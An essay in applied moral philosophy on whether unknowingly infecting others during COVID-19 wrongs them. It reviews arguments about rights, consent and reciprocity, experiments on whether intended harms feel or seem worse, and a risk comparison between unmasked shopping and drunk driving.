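A defender can say that rights sometimes give way, and that the good of leaving the house easily outweighs a tiny risk. Doody thinks this isn't enough. Someone who justifiably overrides a right usually owes compensation. In an example of Thomson's, a climber who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard owes the owner for the damage. By that reasoning, you would owe something to everyone you passed on the way to work. The state would also have some justification for confining people to their rooms at all times,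 because protecting rights is part of its job.

Doody raises several problems with the proposal that people have a right only against *high* risks. Exposure to COVID-19 might lead to a few days in bed, a long illness, hospital or death. Each outcome may be unlikely even though some harm is quite likely, so it is unclear which probability we should compare with the threshold for a high risk. Another problem concerns the number of people exposed. Suppose you have COVID-19 and can either stay in your flat, where you will probably infect your flatmates, or take several buses to a remote cabin. You would pass so many people on the buses that you would be more likely to seriously harm somebody, but the risk to each person would be below the threshold. The proposal therefore seems to imply that you should take the buses.

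Barry and Lazar (2020), in *Justifying Lockdown*, give what seems the right answer to the problem about numbers. If you knew that your action would kill one of a hundred people, it shouldn't matter much that you didn't know which one. The total risk counts, as well as the risk to each person. But this makes it harder to say that the wrong consists entirely in violating one particular person's right.

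A third problem makes intention relevant again. Thomson noticed that lighting a gas stove puts the neighbours at a minute risk of death. Playing Russian roulette on a neighbour would carry exactly the same risk if the revolver had enough chambers. Lighting the stove is fine and playing roulette isn't, so the size of the risk can't be the only thing that matters.

If people had a right only against risks that somebody *aims* to impose, as that might suggest, Kate would violate nobody's rights, since all she wants is an evening out. Neither would a man who loves firing his pistol into the air and doesn't care who is standing nearby. Doody quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who objects that a right would then become something that "only has force when a hostile intention plays on it". McKerlie thinks that rights start in the lives of the people who hold them, and that other people must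 fit their plans around those rights.

Combining the two proposals gives you a right against any risk that somebody aims at you, however small, and against high risks whether or not anyone aims them at you. This gets the cases right, but Doody admits that it looks contrived to fit them. He suggests that a right to respect may lie behind both parts. The roulette player treats his victim as a plaything, and the man with the pistol gives too little weight to other people's safety. This is plausible, but it makes the wrong depend partly on what an act expresses, as resentment does for Strawson, and not only on exposure to the risk.

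Another way to avoid paralysis is to compare the risk someone imposes with the risk they accept. George Fletcher, an American legal scholar, argued in 1972 that people aren't liable for injuries caused by **reciprocal risks**, in which they "subject each other to roughly the same degree of risk". Charles Fried had defended a similar idea two years earlier, arguing that a person lets others endanger him as a way of "purchasing, as it were, the right to pursue his ends". People accept some danger from each other's driving, cooking and coughing, and in return they can drive, cook and go out.

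Fletcher and Fried were writing about legal liability, but their idea is also attractive as a moral rule. In an ordinary winter, all the customers in a bar put one another at slight risk. Carl, with his test and his mask, imposes less risk than he accepts, as far as anyone could tell. Sam and Nell have sore throats and impose more than the others do, and Kate imposes far more. The rule treats Sam and Nell alike because it ignores what each of them noticed.

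Marcel Verweij, who has written on the duty to avoid infecting others with illnesses such as influenza and HIV, argues that the duty to take precautions must not demand too much. If people were responsible for every infection they could have avoided, he argues, living morally would mean obsessing over remote dangers. This limit wouldn't help Kate, who had to give up only one evening, but it might help someone who has to decide every day for months whether to see his friends.

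### Whether going out gives permission

During the pandemic, many people relied on a rougher version of the argument from reciprocity. Davis often heard people defend their outings by saying of the others there, "They're here too, so they can't exactly complain." On this view, anyone who chooses to go out accepts the risk of infection and so gives up any right not to be infected. Barry and Lazar rejected a version of this argument. They said it might work if people could protect themselves without anyone else's cooperation, but most can't, especially those who are poor or vulnerable.

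Davis examines the argument in more detail, focusing on ordinary cases in which people who might be carrying the virus without knowing it choose to visit shops, bars and restaurants. Carl is an example, since his test was wrong. Davis sets aside doctors and ambulance crews, who may infect people in the course of saving many more, prisoners, who can't keep their distance, and people who know that they are infected or have obvious symptoms. He starts from the claim that killing someone wrongs them unless there is a special justification, and that an evening out isn't one.

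A person can accept a risk of harm without consenting to the harm. Davis quotes Jeff McMahan's remark that a man who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood at night accepts the risk of a mugging, but "does not consent to be mugged". If accepting a risk cancelled the right not to be harmed, hardly any criminal would wrong his victim, since most victims know that crime exists. Muggers act on purpose and Carl doesn't, but Davis thinks the point still holds if the walker accepts the risk of being shot by accident during a nearby fight. The walker hasn't given up his right not to be killed.

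A mugging is also one-sided, whereas shoppers put one another at risk. So perhaps each shopper gives up the right in exchange for everyone else doing the same, as boxers seem to do, and as do sexual partners who both know that either might unknowingly have HIV. Davis replies with a case in which Alice drives home drunk and seriously injures Bernice, who is also driving drunk. Bernice may be in no position to criticise Alice, but Davis thinks that Alice has still wronged her. Maheshwari and Nyholm reach a similar verdict about two reckless drunk drivers, who in their view dominate each other as equals.

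The comparison is imperfect because, as a reviewer of Davis's paper pointed out, drunk driving is no use to anyone, while seeing friends is part of a good life. Davis answers that the value of an outing can reduce the blame for a death but can't justify it. That answer relies on his starting point. Someone who believes in reciprocity will say that sober drivers are a better comparison, and it is much less obvious that one sober, careful driver wrongs another when their cars collide. Davis leaves driving aside because most crashes involve somebody's mistake.

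His other objection, that shoppers don't run equal risks, is harder to answer. The person behind you in the queue may be 80, or on drugs that suppress her immune system, or unable to afford a doctor. If you are young and healthy, the risk you impose on her is far greater than the risk she imposes on you, so you aren't making the exchange that Fletcher describes. Davis rejects the reply that the risks need only be equal as far as the shopper can tell, because he thinks a right as important as the right not to be killed requires more. People would have to find out about one another's health, which nobody does in a supermarket. If they did, they would discover either how unequal the risks are or that they can't know how somebody's body will react, and that uncertainty is a reason for more caution.

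When two people impose unequal risks on each other, one can still wrong the other. For example, a mugger wrongs the man he attacks, even if that man carries a gun and is therefore some danger to the mugger.

Doody is more sympathetic to the idea that people can consent by taking part. He uses an example from Thomson, who imagines being mugged while taking a quicker route home from the station through an area of dark warehouses. She has grounds for complaint, but somebody who loses a fair lottery doesn't. Doody adds that a poker player who loses everything to a latecomer can't complain either, although he had never met the latecomer when he sat down. The difference between the poker player and Thomson may be that he was trying to win the other players' money while they were trying to win his. By analogy, people who knowingly put one another at risk in a bar may be consenting.

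Even if that is right, it covers only people who understand the risk and have a real choice. Doody imagines Missy, who doesn't realise the bar is dangerous because she has believed so much misinformation, and Essie, who is there because it is her job. Neither has clearly given up her right. If enough customers fall ill, they will also fill hospital beds that other people need. The customers who do consent presumably accept the usual danger from people who don't know they are ill. They haven't agreed to sit next to Kate, just as a poker player hasn't agreed to play with marked cards.

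Davis goes further and doubts that even explicit consent would be enough. He thinks there must also be a good reason for the risk. A couple who live together and have talked it over may have such a reason, because living apart could damage their relationship, but people who agree to hold an unnecessary party may not. Anyone who thinks adults may take up dangerous sports for fun will probably reject this demanding view of consent.

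### Judging the practice

The strongest answer to Davis is that we should justify the general practice of letting people go out, rather than each shopping trip. The practice may be fair if the activities are worth the risk, everyone has access to them, the danger is fairly shared, and people take precautions such as masks to keep it low. On this view, a person who takes part in a fair practice with due care wrongs nobody, even if someone dies. Davis says that Oberdiek and Jonathan Quong have defended versions of this view. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson similarly thinks that we may put a person at risk only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

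This answer deals with much of the problem of unequal shoppers. An 80-year-old may be in more danger from a young man than he is from her, but she may still be better off in a town where careful people can go out than in one where nobody can deliver her food or repair her heating. If the practice leaves her trapped at home while others enjoy themselves, it is unfair by its own standard, and the town has to change it, for example by requiring masks in food shops.

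Davis replies that the merits of a practice don't settle whether a particular act is permissible. Suppose he had reason to think he was much more likely than usual to be contagious today. A trip to the supermarket would be harder to justify, even though shopping is generally fine. Or suppose that, in the middle of the pandemic, he went there only because he enjoyed wandering the aisles. The value of shopping in general wouldn't justify that trip.

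Both examples are convincing, but a defender of fair practices can accept them. The practice worth defending is something like "go shopping when you need to, and stay at home if you may be ill", and both of Davis's shoppers break that rule. Davis and this defender disagree about Carl, who followed every sensible rule and infected someone anyway. If the man he infected had died, Davis would say that Carl had wrongfully killed him. Davis says the same of a driver who maintains his car, obeys every law and kills a pedestrian in a freak accident. Most people would call the pedestrian's death a terrible misfortune and wouldn't think the driver had wronged anyone, although they would expect him or his insurer to do something for the family.

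Under Davis's standard, most people would have had to isolate themselves almost completely for well over a year to be sure of never wrongfully killing anyone. Even in the Australian state of Victoria, which Doody uses as a stark example, the six lockdowns lasted 262 days in total, and people could still leave home for essential activities. Davis responds to Verweij's worry that a morality can be very demanding for a limited time without being too demanding. His view requires people only to keep their distance until the danger has passed, whereas utilitarianism can require them to sacrifice their own projects throughout their lives.

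That may be a fair reply about a pandemic, but it is weaker for influenza, which returns every winter and was one of Verweij's examples. Davis says his arguments apply to influenza too. If so, the demand to keep away from people would never end, and Walen and Haydar's point about the Bugatti becomes relevant. Most people accept large sacrifices in an emergency because they will get their lives back afterwards.

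Davis still thinks that Verweij's worry is a good reason for leniency, but only about *blame*. One week of quarantine is easy enough, so he would blame somebody who broke it and killed a person almost as much as he would in normal times. But the burdens of a pandemic add up over many months, and he thinks that people who slip occasionally deserve proportionately less blame. Many were also frightened, short of money or confused by rules that kept changing, and most of those who might blame them had behaved in much the same way. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen on the retort "Where do you get off criticizing me for that?", which people can use to challenge a critic's right to criticize them without denying that the criticism is sound.

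For Davis, then, reciprocity affects who may criticise whom, not what people may do to one another. Bernice is poorly placed to criticise Alice. But someone who wore a mask and kept his distance can criticise a person who knew the reasons for those precautions and ignored them, and Davis doesn't extend his leniency to people who ignore precautions in this way.

He also concludes that because infecting people wrongs them, governments have a stronger case for mask rules and quarantines than they would if everyone who went out had given up the right to complain. He thinks most people who pass on the virus aren't very blameworthy, which is a reason not to prosecute them, apart from the difficulty of proving who infected whom. On his view, Carl also deserves hardly any blame, but he had no right to make a stranger ill.

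## Do intended injuries hurt more? The experiments

The arguments so far depend on the opening example's stipulation that Paul's stranger and Carl's stranger had equally bad weeks. But a man who knows somebody hit him on purpose might feel more pain than a man with the same bruise who knows it was an accident. If so, intent would affect the harm as well as the wrong and the blame. Psychologists have tested this by giving people electric shocks. Others have tested whether people who only hear about an injury think it is bigger when somebody intended it.

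### Shocks that a stranger chose

Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), told volunteers that a partner in the next room would choose tasks for them. The partner was really working for the experimenters. Sometimes the choice was between judging the pitch of tones and rating an electric shock to the wrist. In one group, the partner chose the shock and the volunteer received it. In the other, the partner chose the tones, but the volunteer knew that the experimenters had switched the tasks without telling the partner, so the shock came anyway. All the volunteers saw the partner's choice and the coming task on a screen, so the unintended shocks were no more surprising than the intended ones. Gray and Wegner set the voltage for each volunteer at a level that person found "very uncomfortable".

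In practice rounds, before the partner chose anything, the two groups gave similar ratings. After that, shocks the partner had chosen averaged 3.62 on a seven-point discomfort scale, and shocks the partner hadn't chosen averaged 3.00. Ratings also fell during the session as people got used to the shocks, except among those who thought their partner was choosing them.

If intent made no difference, a gap at least this big would appear by chance about three times in a hundred (p = .03). That is fairly weak evidence from one experiment with 43 people. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true gap between 0.05 and 1.2 points, so the effect could be large or almost nothing. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, since a modest gap would not have passed the statistical test. Each shock lasted only a thousandth of a second, so we can only guess whether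 knowing about malice would make a week with a broken nose more painful.

The partner was acting and wished the volunteers no harm, so the extra discomfort came from what the volunteers believed about the partner. An earlier experiment makes it plausible that a belief could do this. In *The meaning of pain influences its experienced intensity* (2004), researchers held a very cold metal bar against the necks of 31 students, and those who had been led to think it was hot found it more painful.

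### Later experiments

The closest thing to a replication is also by Gray. *The Power of Good Intentions* (2012) recruited 84 people and excluded 12 who didn't believe the story. It kept a malicious and an unintended condition and added a kind one, in which the partner supposedly believed that every shock would earn the volunteer a ticket in a $50 lottery. Adjusted for the practice ratings, average discomfort was 4.48 for malicious shocks, 4.23 for unintended ones and 3.95 for kind ones.

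Gray reports all three differences as statistically significant. But the gap between malicious and unintended shocks is 0.25 points, less than half the original gap. The standard errors he gives for the two averages are 0.13 and 0.11, which makes the gap about one and a half times its standard error. Researchers usually look for about twice. The evidence for a difference between malicious and kindly meant shocks is much stronger.

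Gray also asked the volunteers whether their partner had intended the shocks and whether the partner had their best interests at heart. Only the second answer predicted how much the shocks hurt. This fits the suspicion that people mind the ill will behind a punch more than the intention itself.

The kind shocks suggest that Gray's own explanation of the effect is incomplete. He proposed in the *Harvard Gazette* (2008) that pain is a warning, and that an intended harm signals a continuing threat, whereas an accident probably won't happen again. But a partner who thinks he is winning you lottery tickets will also keep shocking you. In the 2012 experiment, the kind partner chose the shock exactly as often as the malicious one, yet the kind shocks hurt least. If the likelihood of repetition explained the whole effect, they should have hurt about as much as the malicious ones.

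Another laboratory, at University College London, found that kindness lowered pain ratings but malice did not raise them. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) had one volunteer decide how to divide 24 shocks with another. The 25 recipients rated their shocks on a ten-point scale, including some that a computer had divided at random. When the other person had taken 18 shocks and left them 6, they rated those 6 about 0.65 points lower than the same number from the computer. When the other person had taken 6 and left them 18, their ratings were almost identical to those they gave when the computer had divided the shocks.

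Story and colleagues offer a reason for the missing effect. Ratings rose with the number of shocks but levelled off at the higher numbers, so a mean partner may not have been able to make 18 shocks feel any worse. Another possible reason is that these partners weren't malicious. Somebody who gives another person 18 shocks to avoid taking them himself is putting his own comfort first, as Kate did when she went to the bar. The experiment showed no sign that selfishness adds to pain, but it was too small to settle the question.

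Studies comparing intentional with unintentional harm have produced conflicting results, even when the same research group ran them, according to Nicolardi, Panasiti and colleagues (2020) in *Pain perception during social interactions is modulated by self-related and moral contextual cues*. In their experiment, 32 people received shares of pain or money from a partner simulated by a computer. Participants reported less pain after very unequal divisions than after equal ones, perhaps because the unfairness distracted them, although they reported more when the division went against them. A review of 26 experiments, *The Social Modulation of Pain*, includes one in which a more threatening social situation raised pain ratings only among people who tend to catastrophise about pain, and another in which an unpleasant encounter with a stranger reduced pain.

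Social context does seem to affect pain in general. A later review, *The influence of social signals on the self-experience of pain*, found that a social manipulation changed pain ratings in 16 of 19 experiments. The narrower claim, that the same injury hurts more when it is inflicted maliciously, is plausible but has much less evidence.

### Adding up somebody else's losses

The evidence about onlookers is stronger, partly because some of the experiments had a correct answer. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, psychologists at Princeton, published the main ones in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not* (2013). In the first, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it deliberately so that the staff would work harder. The loss of pay was the same in both versions. The second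 group rated the harm 39 per cent higher, according to *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* (Moyer, 2013).

That result may reflect a real difference in harm, because employees whose boss cuts their pay on purpose have also learned that they can't trust him. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Its 55 participants read about a town that had run short of water, then watched a list of losses go by quickly on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. They had to estimate the total, which was $2,862. Moyer reports that people who thought the cause was an accident guessed $2,753 on average. People who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose guessed $5,120, nearly 80 per cent too much.

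The two accounts of this experiment differ on what the comparison group read, which matters for infection. Moyer says they read about a man who diverted the river by accident. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Intent to Harm*, says they read about a drought. If they read about a drought, the experiment compared a wrongdoer with a natural event, which is a poor comparison for a person like Nell. The experiment with the chief executive did compare a deliberate act with a human mistake, but it had no correct total to check the answers against.

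Ames and Fiske tested some other explanations. People might have been careless, so the experimenters offered money for accurate estimates, but the exaggeration persisted. Or they might have been adding something for punishment. American courts distinguish compensatory damages, which cover the loss, from punitive damages, which punish the person who caused it. Participants given separate spaces for the total losses and for punitive damages still overstated the losses. This is a problem for the earlier suggestion that Paul and Nell should pay the same compensation for the same loss, because jurors who try to follow that rule may honestly judge that Paul caused a larger loss.

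Ames and Fiske favour the explanation that people want to blame someone who does harm on purpose, and so exaggerate the damage to build a case against him. In their data, the desire to blame fully accounted for the effect of intent on the damage estimates. This is some evidence for their explanation, but such an analysis can't easily show which came first. People may have wanted to blame the man more because they thought the damage was greater.

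They therefore looked for a more direct measure. Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, borrowed methods from animal research, where experimenters infer what an animal wants from what it will work for. Participants who had learned of an intentional harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks than participants who had learned of an unintentional one. A second experiment measured how hard, how fast and how long participants worked at it. Deliberate harm does seem to make people want to blame, but these results don't establish that this desire is what inflates the estimates.

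People also attribute a greater capacity to suffer to victims they think were harmed on purpose. In experiments that Moyer describes, people read about a nurse who cut off the food supply of Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Readers who thought the nurse had done it on purpose credited Ann with more mental faculties than readers who thought it was unintentional. Readers also thought a robot and a corpse were more aware if somebody had mistreated them.

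### What the word "harmful" measures

Legal training doesn't remove the effect. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, gave short stories to 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people with no law degree. In half the stories someone hurt a victim deliberately, and in the other half they caused equivalent harm by accident. Participants rated how wrong each act was, how much punishment it deserved and how harmful it was, from 1 to 9. All three groups rated the deliberate acts as more harmful than the accidental ones.

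The judges and attorneys rated accidental harms as less serious than the lay group did, but the two groups rated deliberate harms about the same. Baez and colleagues conclude that the experts were less biased about accidents. But these ratings also mean that intent had a larger effect on how the experts rated equal harms, and by that measure they did worse than the lay group. The experts did better with gruesome descriptions, which led the lay group to judge acts as morally worse but had no such effect on the experts.

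The ratings may not be a mistake. If both victims die, they suffer the same harm, but the question was how harmful the *action* was, and people may hear that as a question about what kind of act it was. Killing someone deliberately is a more dangerous kind of act than having a mishap at work, because a person who has done it once may do it again. Lawyers might be especially likely to hear the question that way, because their work involves distinguishing crimes from accidents. Participants could express disapproval in the two other ratings, which makes it less likely that they were simply using "harmful" to mean "wrong", but doesn't rule it out.

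The same doubt affects any study that relies on a rating scale. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and White participants rated the harm done by acts of cultural appropriation at 4.49 on average when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 when participants weren't told the intention and 2.32 when the person had good intentions. Nobody can say which of these ratings is right. The estimates of the water losses are better evidence of a mistake, because anyone could have found the correct total by adding up the list.

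### Disapproval and danger

Disapproval can also affect how likely people think a harm is. In July 2020 the Texas Medical Association published a chart that ranked going to the beach as a higher COVID-19 risk than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although researchers had already found that outdoor spaces were safer than indoor ones. In *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues suspected that such charts confused how dangerous an activity was with whether people ought to be doing it.

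O'Connor and colleagues tested this on 841 Americans, using stories that kept the exposure the same and varied the reason for it. In one, Joe gets stuck in a lift for 25 minutes with five strangers while on an errand, such as restoring an elderly neighbour's air conditioning in dangerous heat or buying cocaine. In another, Olivia spends two minutes in a small room with twelve friends, because she chose to drop in on their party or because her flatmate arranged it without telling her. People judged the exposure riskier when the reason was morally bad, and also when the exposure was intentional. The importance of the errand made little difference once the researchers allowed for how moral it seemed. They also mention an earlier study in which people thought children left alone were in more danger if their parents had left for a disreputable reason.

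The effects were small, and the participants leaned left politically. Some may also have made reasonable inferences about details the stories left out. For example, a man on his way to a drug dealer may seem less likely to be wearing a mask. But such inferences don't easily explain Olivia's two minutes, because the room and the friends are the same.

The participants were estimating Joe's and Olivia's own chances of infection, but people probably make the same mistake about the danger to others. If so, they overestimate the risk from someone like Kate, who goes out for fun, compared with that from the woman in the opening paragraph who goes to work with flu. The virus spreads as easily at work as in a bar if both are equally crowded and poorly ventilated.

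### Victims who never find out

If malice does make an injury hurt more, the extra pain is part of the harm and gives the victim a reason to care about intent that would pass Carlsmith's test. But malice can add pain only if the victim believes that somebody meant to hurt him. Paul's stranger saw the fist coming, whereas Kate's stranger falls ill days later and probably has no idea where he caught it. Until he finds out, Kate's state of mind can't make his fever feel worse. If he later heard that she had known she was contagious, he might well be angry, and perhaps feel worse, but Story and colleagues found no extra pain from a partner's selfishness.

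The effect also seems too small to dominate a comparison of injuries. A seven-point scale can't really establish that a rating of 3.62 rather than 3.00 means a fifth more pain, but suppose it does. A malicious punch that hurt for seven days would then be about as bad as an accidental one that hurt for eight and a half. If Nell's flu hurt her stranger as much as the accidental punch would, but for nine days, the flu would still do more harm.

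In the water experiment, people judged the unintended damage about right but overestimated the deliberate damage. The extra $2,258 in damage they perceived when a man diverted the river on purpose was not a real loss to the town. This error distorts the comparison between punches and infections, because it makes careless harms look smaller relative to deliberate ones than they are. Ames and Fiske warn that, for this reason, governments may spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks and too little on problems such as malnutrition.

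The earlier example of the town with money for only one measure shows how this could happen. Suppose that patrols would still prevent 140 days of pain a year, but ventilation would prevent only 225. Ventilation is still much the better choice. But if the councillors inflate the harm from punches as much as people inflated the water losses, they will think patrols would prevent about 250 days of pain and choose them. Since neither money nor a separate space for punishment stopped participants from inflating the harm, the councillors would do better to have someone add up the days of pain before that person learns what caused it.

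## Is going unmasked like driving drunk?

Drunk drivers seldom mean to hurt anybody, yet every American state punishes them, whether or not they crash. If going out unmasked in an epidemic is like driving drunk, it is much more serious than bad manners. Jonathan Spelman, a philosopher at Ohio Northern University, argues in *Mask-less Shopping Is Like Drunk Driving* (2022) that the two are alike, and that every state should therefore outlaw going out unmasked in an epidemic. He wrote the paper in October 2020, before the first vaccination campaigns.

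### Doug's pizza and Mason's ice cream

Spelman first rejects a simpler argument for mask laws, that they reduce infections and governments should adopt any policy that improves public health. By that reasoning, governments should also slash highway speed limits and ban skiing, junk food and cigarettes. Most people would reject these policies because they accept some danger in return for things they value. Spelman thinks drunk driving differs from skiing because it endangers other people who haven't agreed to the risk.

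In his example, Doug drinks several beers while watching baseball and orders a pizza. It occurs to him that he might not be fit to drive. He could have the pizza delivered, but he wants to save a few dollars and thinks delivery is for lazy people. He drives, telling himself it is probably safe. A police officer stops him on the way home because of a broken tail-light and finds that his blood alcohol is 0.1 per cent, above the legal limit of 0.08. Doug has hurt nobody, but hardly anyone thinks the law should allow what he did.

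Mason goes shopping for ice cream without a mask because he finds masks uncomfortable and thinks people who wear them are cowardly. He has no symptoms of COVID-19, but he meets a lot of people at work and knows that people can spread the virus before they feel ill. He tells himself it is probably safe. Spelman argues that Mason and the drunk driver both significantly endanger people who haven't consented, and do it for a trivial benefit, so if the state should forbid one of these acts, it should forbid the other.

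The two men's states of mind are very similar, since both notice a danger and go ahead anyway, like Sam in the opening example. They also gain similarly little, since a mask is a minor nuisance for most people. But a trivial benefit can justify a small enough risk, as it does when someone lights a gas stove to make tea. The comparison therefore depends on whether Mason endangers people "significantly", and Spelman gives no figure for that.

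### Exemptions, limits and ignition locks

Spelman does answer several other objections. One is that nobody needs to drive drunk, whereas some people can't safely wear a mask, including children under two and people with certain breathing problems. He replies that the law can exempt them. Even if a few people needed to drive drunk, that would be no reason to let everyone do it.

A harder objection is that drunk-driving laws apply only above a certain blood-alcohol level, whereas a mask law also covers people who aren't infected and endanger nobody. Spelman points out that anyone who raises this objection concedes that the state may punish *infected* people who shop unmasked, even if they infect no one. He also thinks a law limited to infected people would fail. Police can spot drunk drivers by their swerving and erratic braking, then test them quickly and cheaply. But infected shoppers look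 like everybody else, and tests were slow and scarce in 2020, so the police would have caught almost no one. Officers would also have had to guess whom to test, and he feared that they would pick on racial minorities.

These are good reasons for a rule that covers everyone, but they concern enforcement. A state may need to forbid harmless behaviour to stop dangerous behaviour that looks the same, but that doesn't make Mason as dangerous as Doug.

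The last objection is that a mask law is more like a law putting an ignition lock in every car than a ban on drunk driving. These locks stop the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test, and no state requires them for all drivers. Spelman has some sympathy for requiring them, but calculates that they would cost far more than masks for each life saved. Monitoring the locks in every American vehicle would cost $200 billion to $267 billion a year, or $19 million to $25 million a life even if they prevented all 10,511 deaths in drunk-driving crashes in 2018. Masks at $10 a person would cost $3.3 billion, so they would match the locks' cost per life saved if they saved 132 to 174 lives a year. He cites a forecast that near-universal masking would save more than 46,000 lives in twelve weeks.

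This calculation compares two policies, and it gives a good reason to prefer masks to locks. Spelman also notes that drunk driving killed about 29 Americans a day while COVID-19 killed hundreds. But a daily total depends on how many people do something as well as how dangerous it is, and people caught COVID-19 at home and at work as well as in shops. He never compares the risk of one trip by Doug with that of one trip by Mason.

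### One drunk journey

For Doug, the simplest method is to divide the number of other people drunk drivers kill in a year by the number of drunk journeys. NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency, counts 11,904 deaths in 2024 in crashes involving a driver at or above 0.08 per cent. The drunk drivers themselves accounted for 7,247 of these deaths. The other 4,657 people killed were 1,483 of their passengers, 1,858 people in other vehicles and 1,316 people outside any vehicle, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

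The CDC estimates that Americans drove drunk about 125 million times in 2020, based on a survey asking adults how often in the past 30 days they had driven after "perhaps too much to drink". That works out to one death for every 27,000 journeys. The death figure is from 2024, but this hardly matters because drunk-driving crashes killed about as many people in 2020. Leaving out the passengers, some of whom chose to get in, the rate is one death for every 39,000 journeys.

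Alcohol doesn't cause every death in a crash involving a drunk driver. These crashes account for 30 per cent of American road deaths, but IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*, from a research institute funded by insurers, reports that keeping all drunk drivers off the roads would prevent about 25 per cent. Counting only the preventable deaths lowers the estimated risk of drunk driving by only a sixth.

The survey figure is a bigger problem, because people may not admit to driving drunk or may not realise they did. If the average journey is ten miles, 125 million journeys come to about 0.04 per cent of the miles Americans drive. Yet a fifth of the drivers in fatal crashes are drunk, which would make a drunk driver several hundred times as dangerous as other drivers. In *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, Levitt and Porter (2001) estimated from data on fatal two-car crashes that legally drunk drivers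 were 13 times as dangerous as sober ones. Studies based on roadside breath tests had given higher figures, but these were still far below several hundred, so the survey probably misses most drunk journeys.

Steven Levitt told HealthDay (2001) that a drunk driver had about a one in 5 million chance of a fatal crash per mile, or one in 500,000 over ten miles. Since about two in five of those killed are people other than the drunk driver, the chance of killing someone else over ten miles is roughly one in a million. This may be too low for today, because the data are from the 1980s and early 1990s, and *The Excess Mortality Risk and Prevalence of Drinking-and-Driving in the United States* found that the extra danger from drinking drivers rose steadily until 2012. So Doug's chance of killing someone on a ten-mile trip is between one in 27,000 and one in a million, and probably well below one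 in 27,000.

### Three shoppers

Mason's risk is the chance that he is infectious, multiplied by the number of people he would infect if he were and by the chance that each of them would die. England in January 2021 is a good place to estimate it because researchers were testing random samples of the population. January was also the most dangerous month of the period they studied. Ward, Fyles and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* that 0.97 per cent of infections that month were fatal.

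The number of infections per trip is much harder to estimate. *Modelling COVID-19 transmission in supermarkets using an agent-based model* (Ying and O'Clery, 2021) simulates a small store where customers stay about six minutes. Of 2,143 customers a day, about 39 were infectious, and other people spent a total of 95 minutes within roughly two metres of them, or about 2.4 minutes per infectious customer. The paper's figure for how easily the virus spreads can't be right, since it would mean one infection in the store every 20,000 years.

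A better figure comes from the contact-tracing app used by millions of people in England and Wales. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, found a 1.1 per cent chance of a reported infection for each hour spent near an infected person. The country as a whole had two to three times as many infections as reported cases. If the true rate was therefore about 2.75 per cent an hour, an infectious customer who spends 2.4 minutes near others infects someone on about one visit in 900. This is an underestimate, because the simulation leaves out virus that drifts further through the air.

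A much higher estimate comes from asking people where they had been. *Settings for non-household transmission of SARS-CoV-2 during the second lockdown* attributed 35 per cent of infections caught outside the home in England and Wales to shopping. Ferretti and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of transmissions happened within households, which leaves 60 per cent elsewhere. If each infected person infects one other on average, they cause about 0.2 infections in shops. If they make two shopping trips while infectious, that is about 0.1 infections per trip, or one infection for every ten trips.

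One in ten is probably too high for a quick trip to buy ice cream. The 35 per cent comes from a lockdown, when there were few other places to catch the virus. After the restrictions ended, *Relative contribution of essential and non-essential activities to SARS-CoV-2 transmission* found that people who shopped more often had lower odds of infection. In *Risk factors for COVID-19 transmission in England*, Moore, Turner and colleagues (2024) found that 2.4 per cent of the close contacts whom infected patients named from hairdressers, beauty salons and similar places later tested positive. At that rate, Mason would need about four contacts as close as a haircut to cause 0.1 infections.

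The table applies both estimates to three shoppers. For the surge, it uses the 1.87 per cent of people in England who were infected in January 2021, which Ying and O'Clery took from the national survey. This is slightly high for someone like Mason, since it includes people with symptoms. For the quiet period, it uses an assumed rate of one infectious person in 1,000. It uses the January 2021 fatality rate throughout to isolate the effect of prevalence.

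| Journey | Chance he is infectious | Chance he kills someone, high estimate | Chance he kills someone, low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper with no symptoms, few infections about | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 90 million |
| Shopper with no symptoms, January 2021 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| Shopper who knows he is infected | certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Drunk driver, ten miles | does not apply | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 1 million |

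The shopper who knows he is infected is more than ten times as dangerous as Doug on either pair of estimates. Mason in a surge is between a fifth and a half as dangerous as Doug. These ratios are rough, because the high estimate could be right for shopping and the low one for driving, or the reverse. Even so, Spelman's comparison holds up reasonably well for the winter after he wrote.

The comparison with drunk driving doesn't hold when few people are infected, and sober driving is then a better one. In the United States, crashes without a drunk driver killed 27,350 people in 2024, over about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. That is one death for every 12 million ten-mile journeys, counting the drivers' own deaths. Mason's risk in a quiet period is similar, between one in a million and one in 90 million.

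The setting also matters a great deal. Suppose someone with COVID-19 had spent an evening like Kate's in January 2021, sitting close to five people for three hours. At the app's rate, she would cause about 0.4 infections and have a one in 250 chance of killing someone. That risk is about a hundred times the high estimate for a drunk journey.

### What the mask changes

The table shows the risk from going shopping at all, but Mason's choice was whether to wear a mask when he went. If a mask would have stopped half of the infections, only half of his risk comes from leaving it off. In contrast, nearly all of Doug's risk comes from the alcohol, because sober drivers are much safer.

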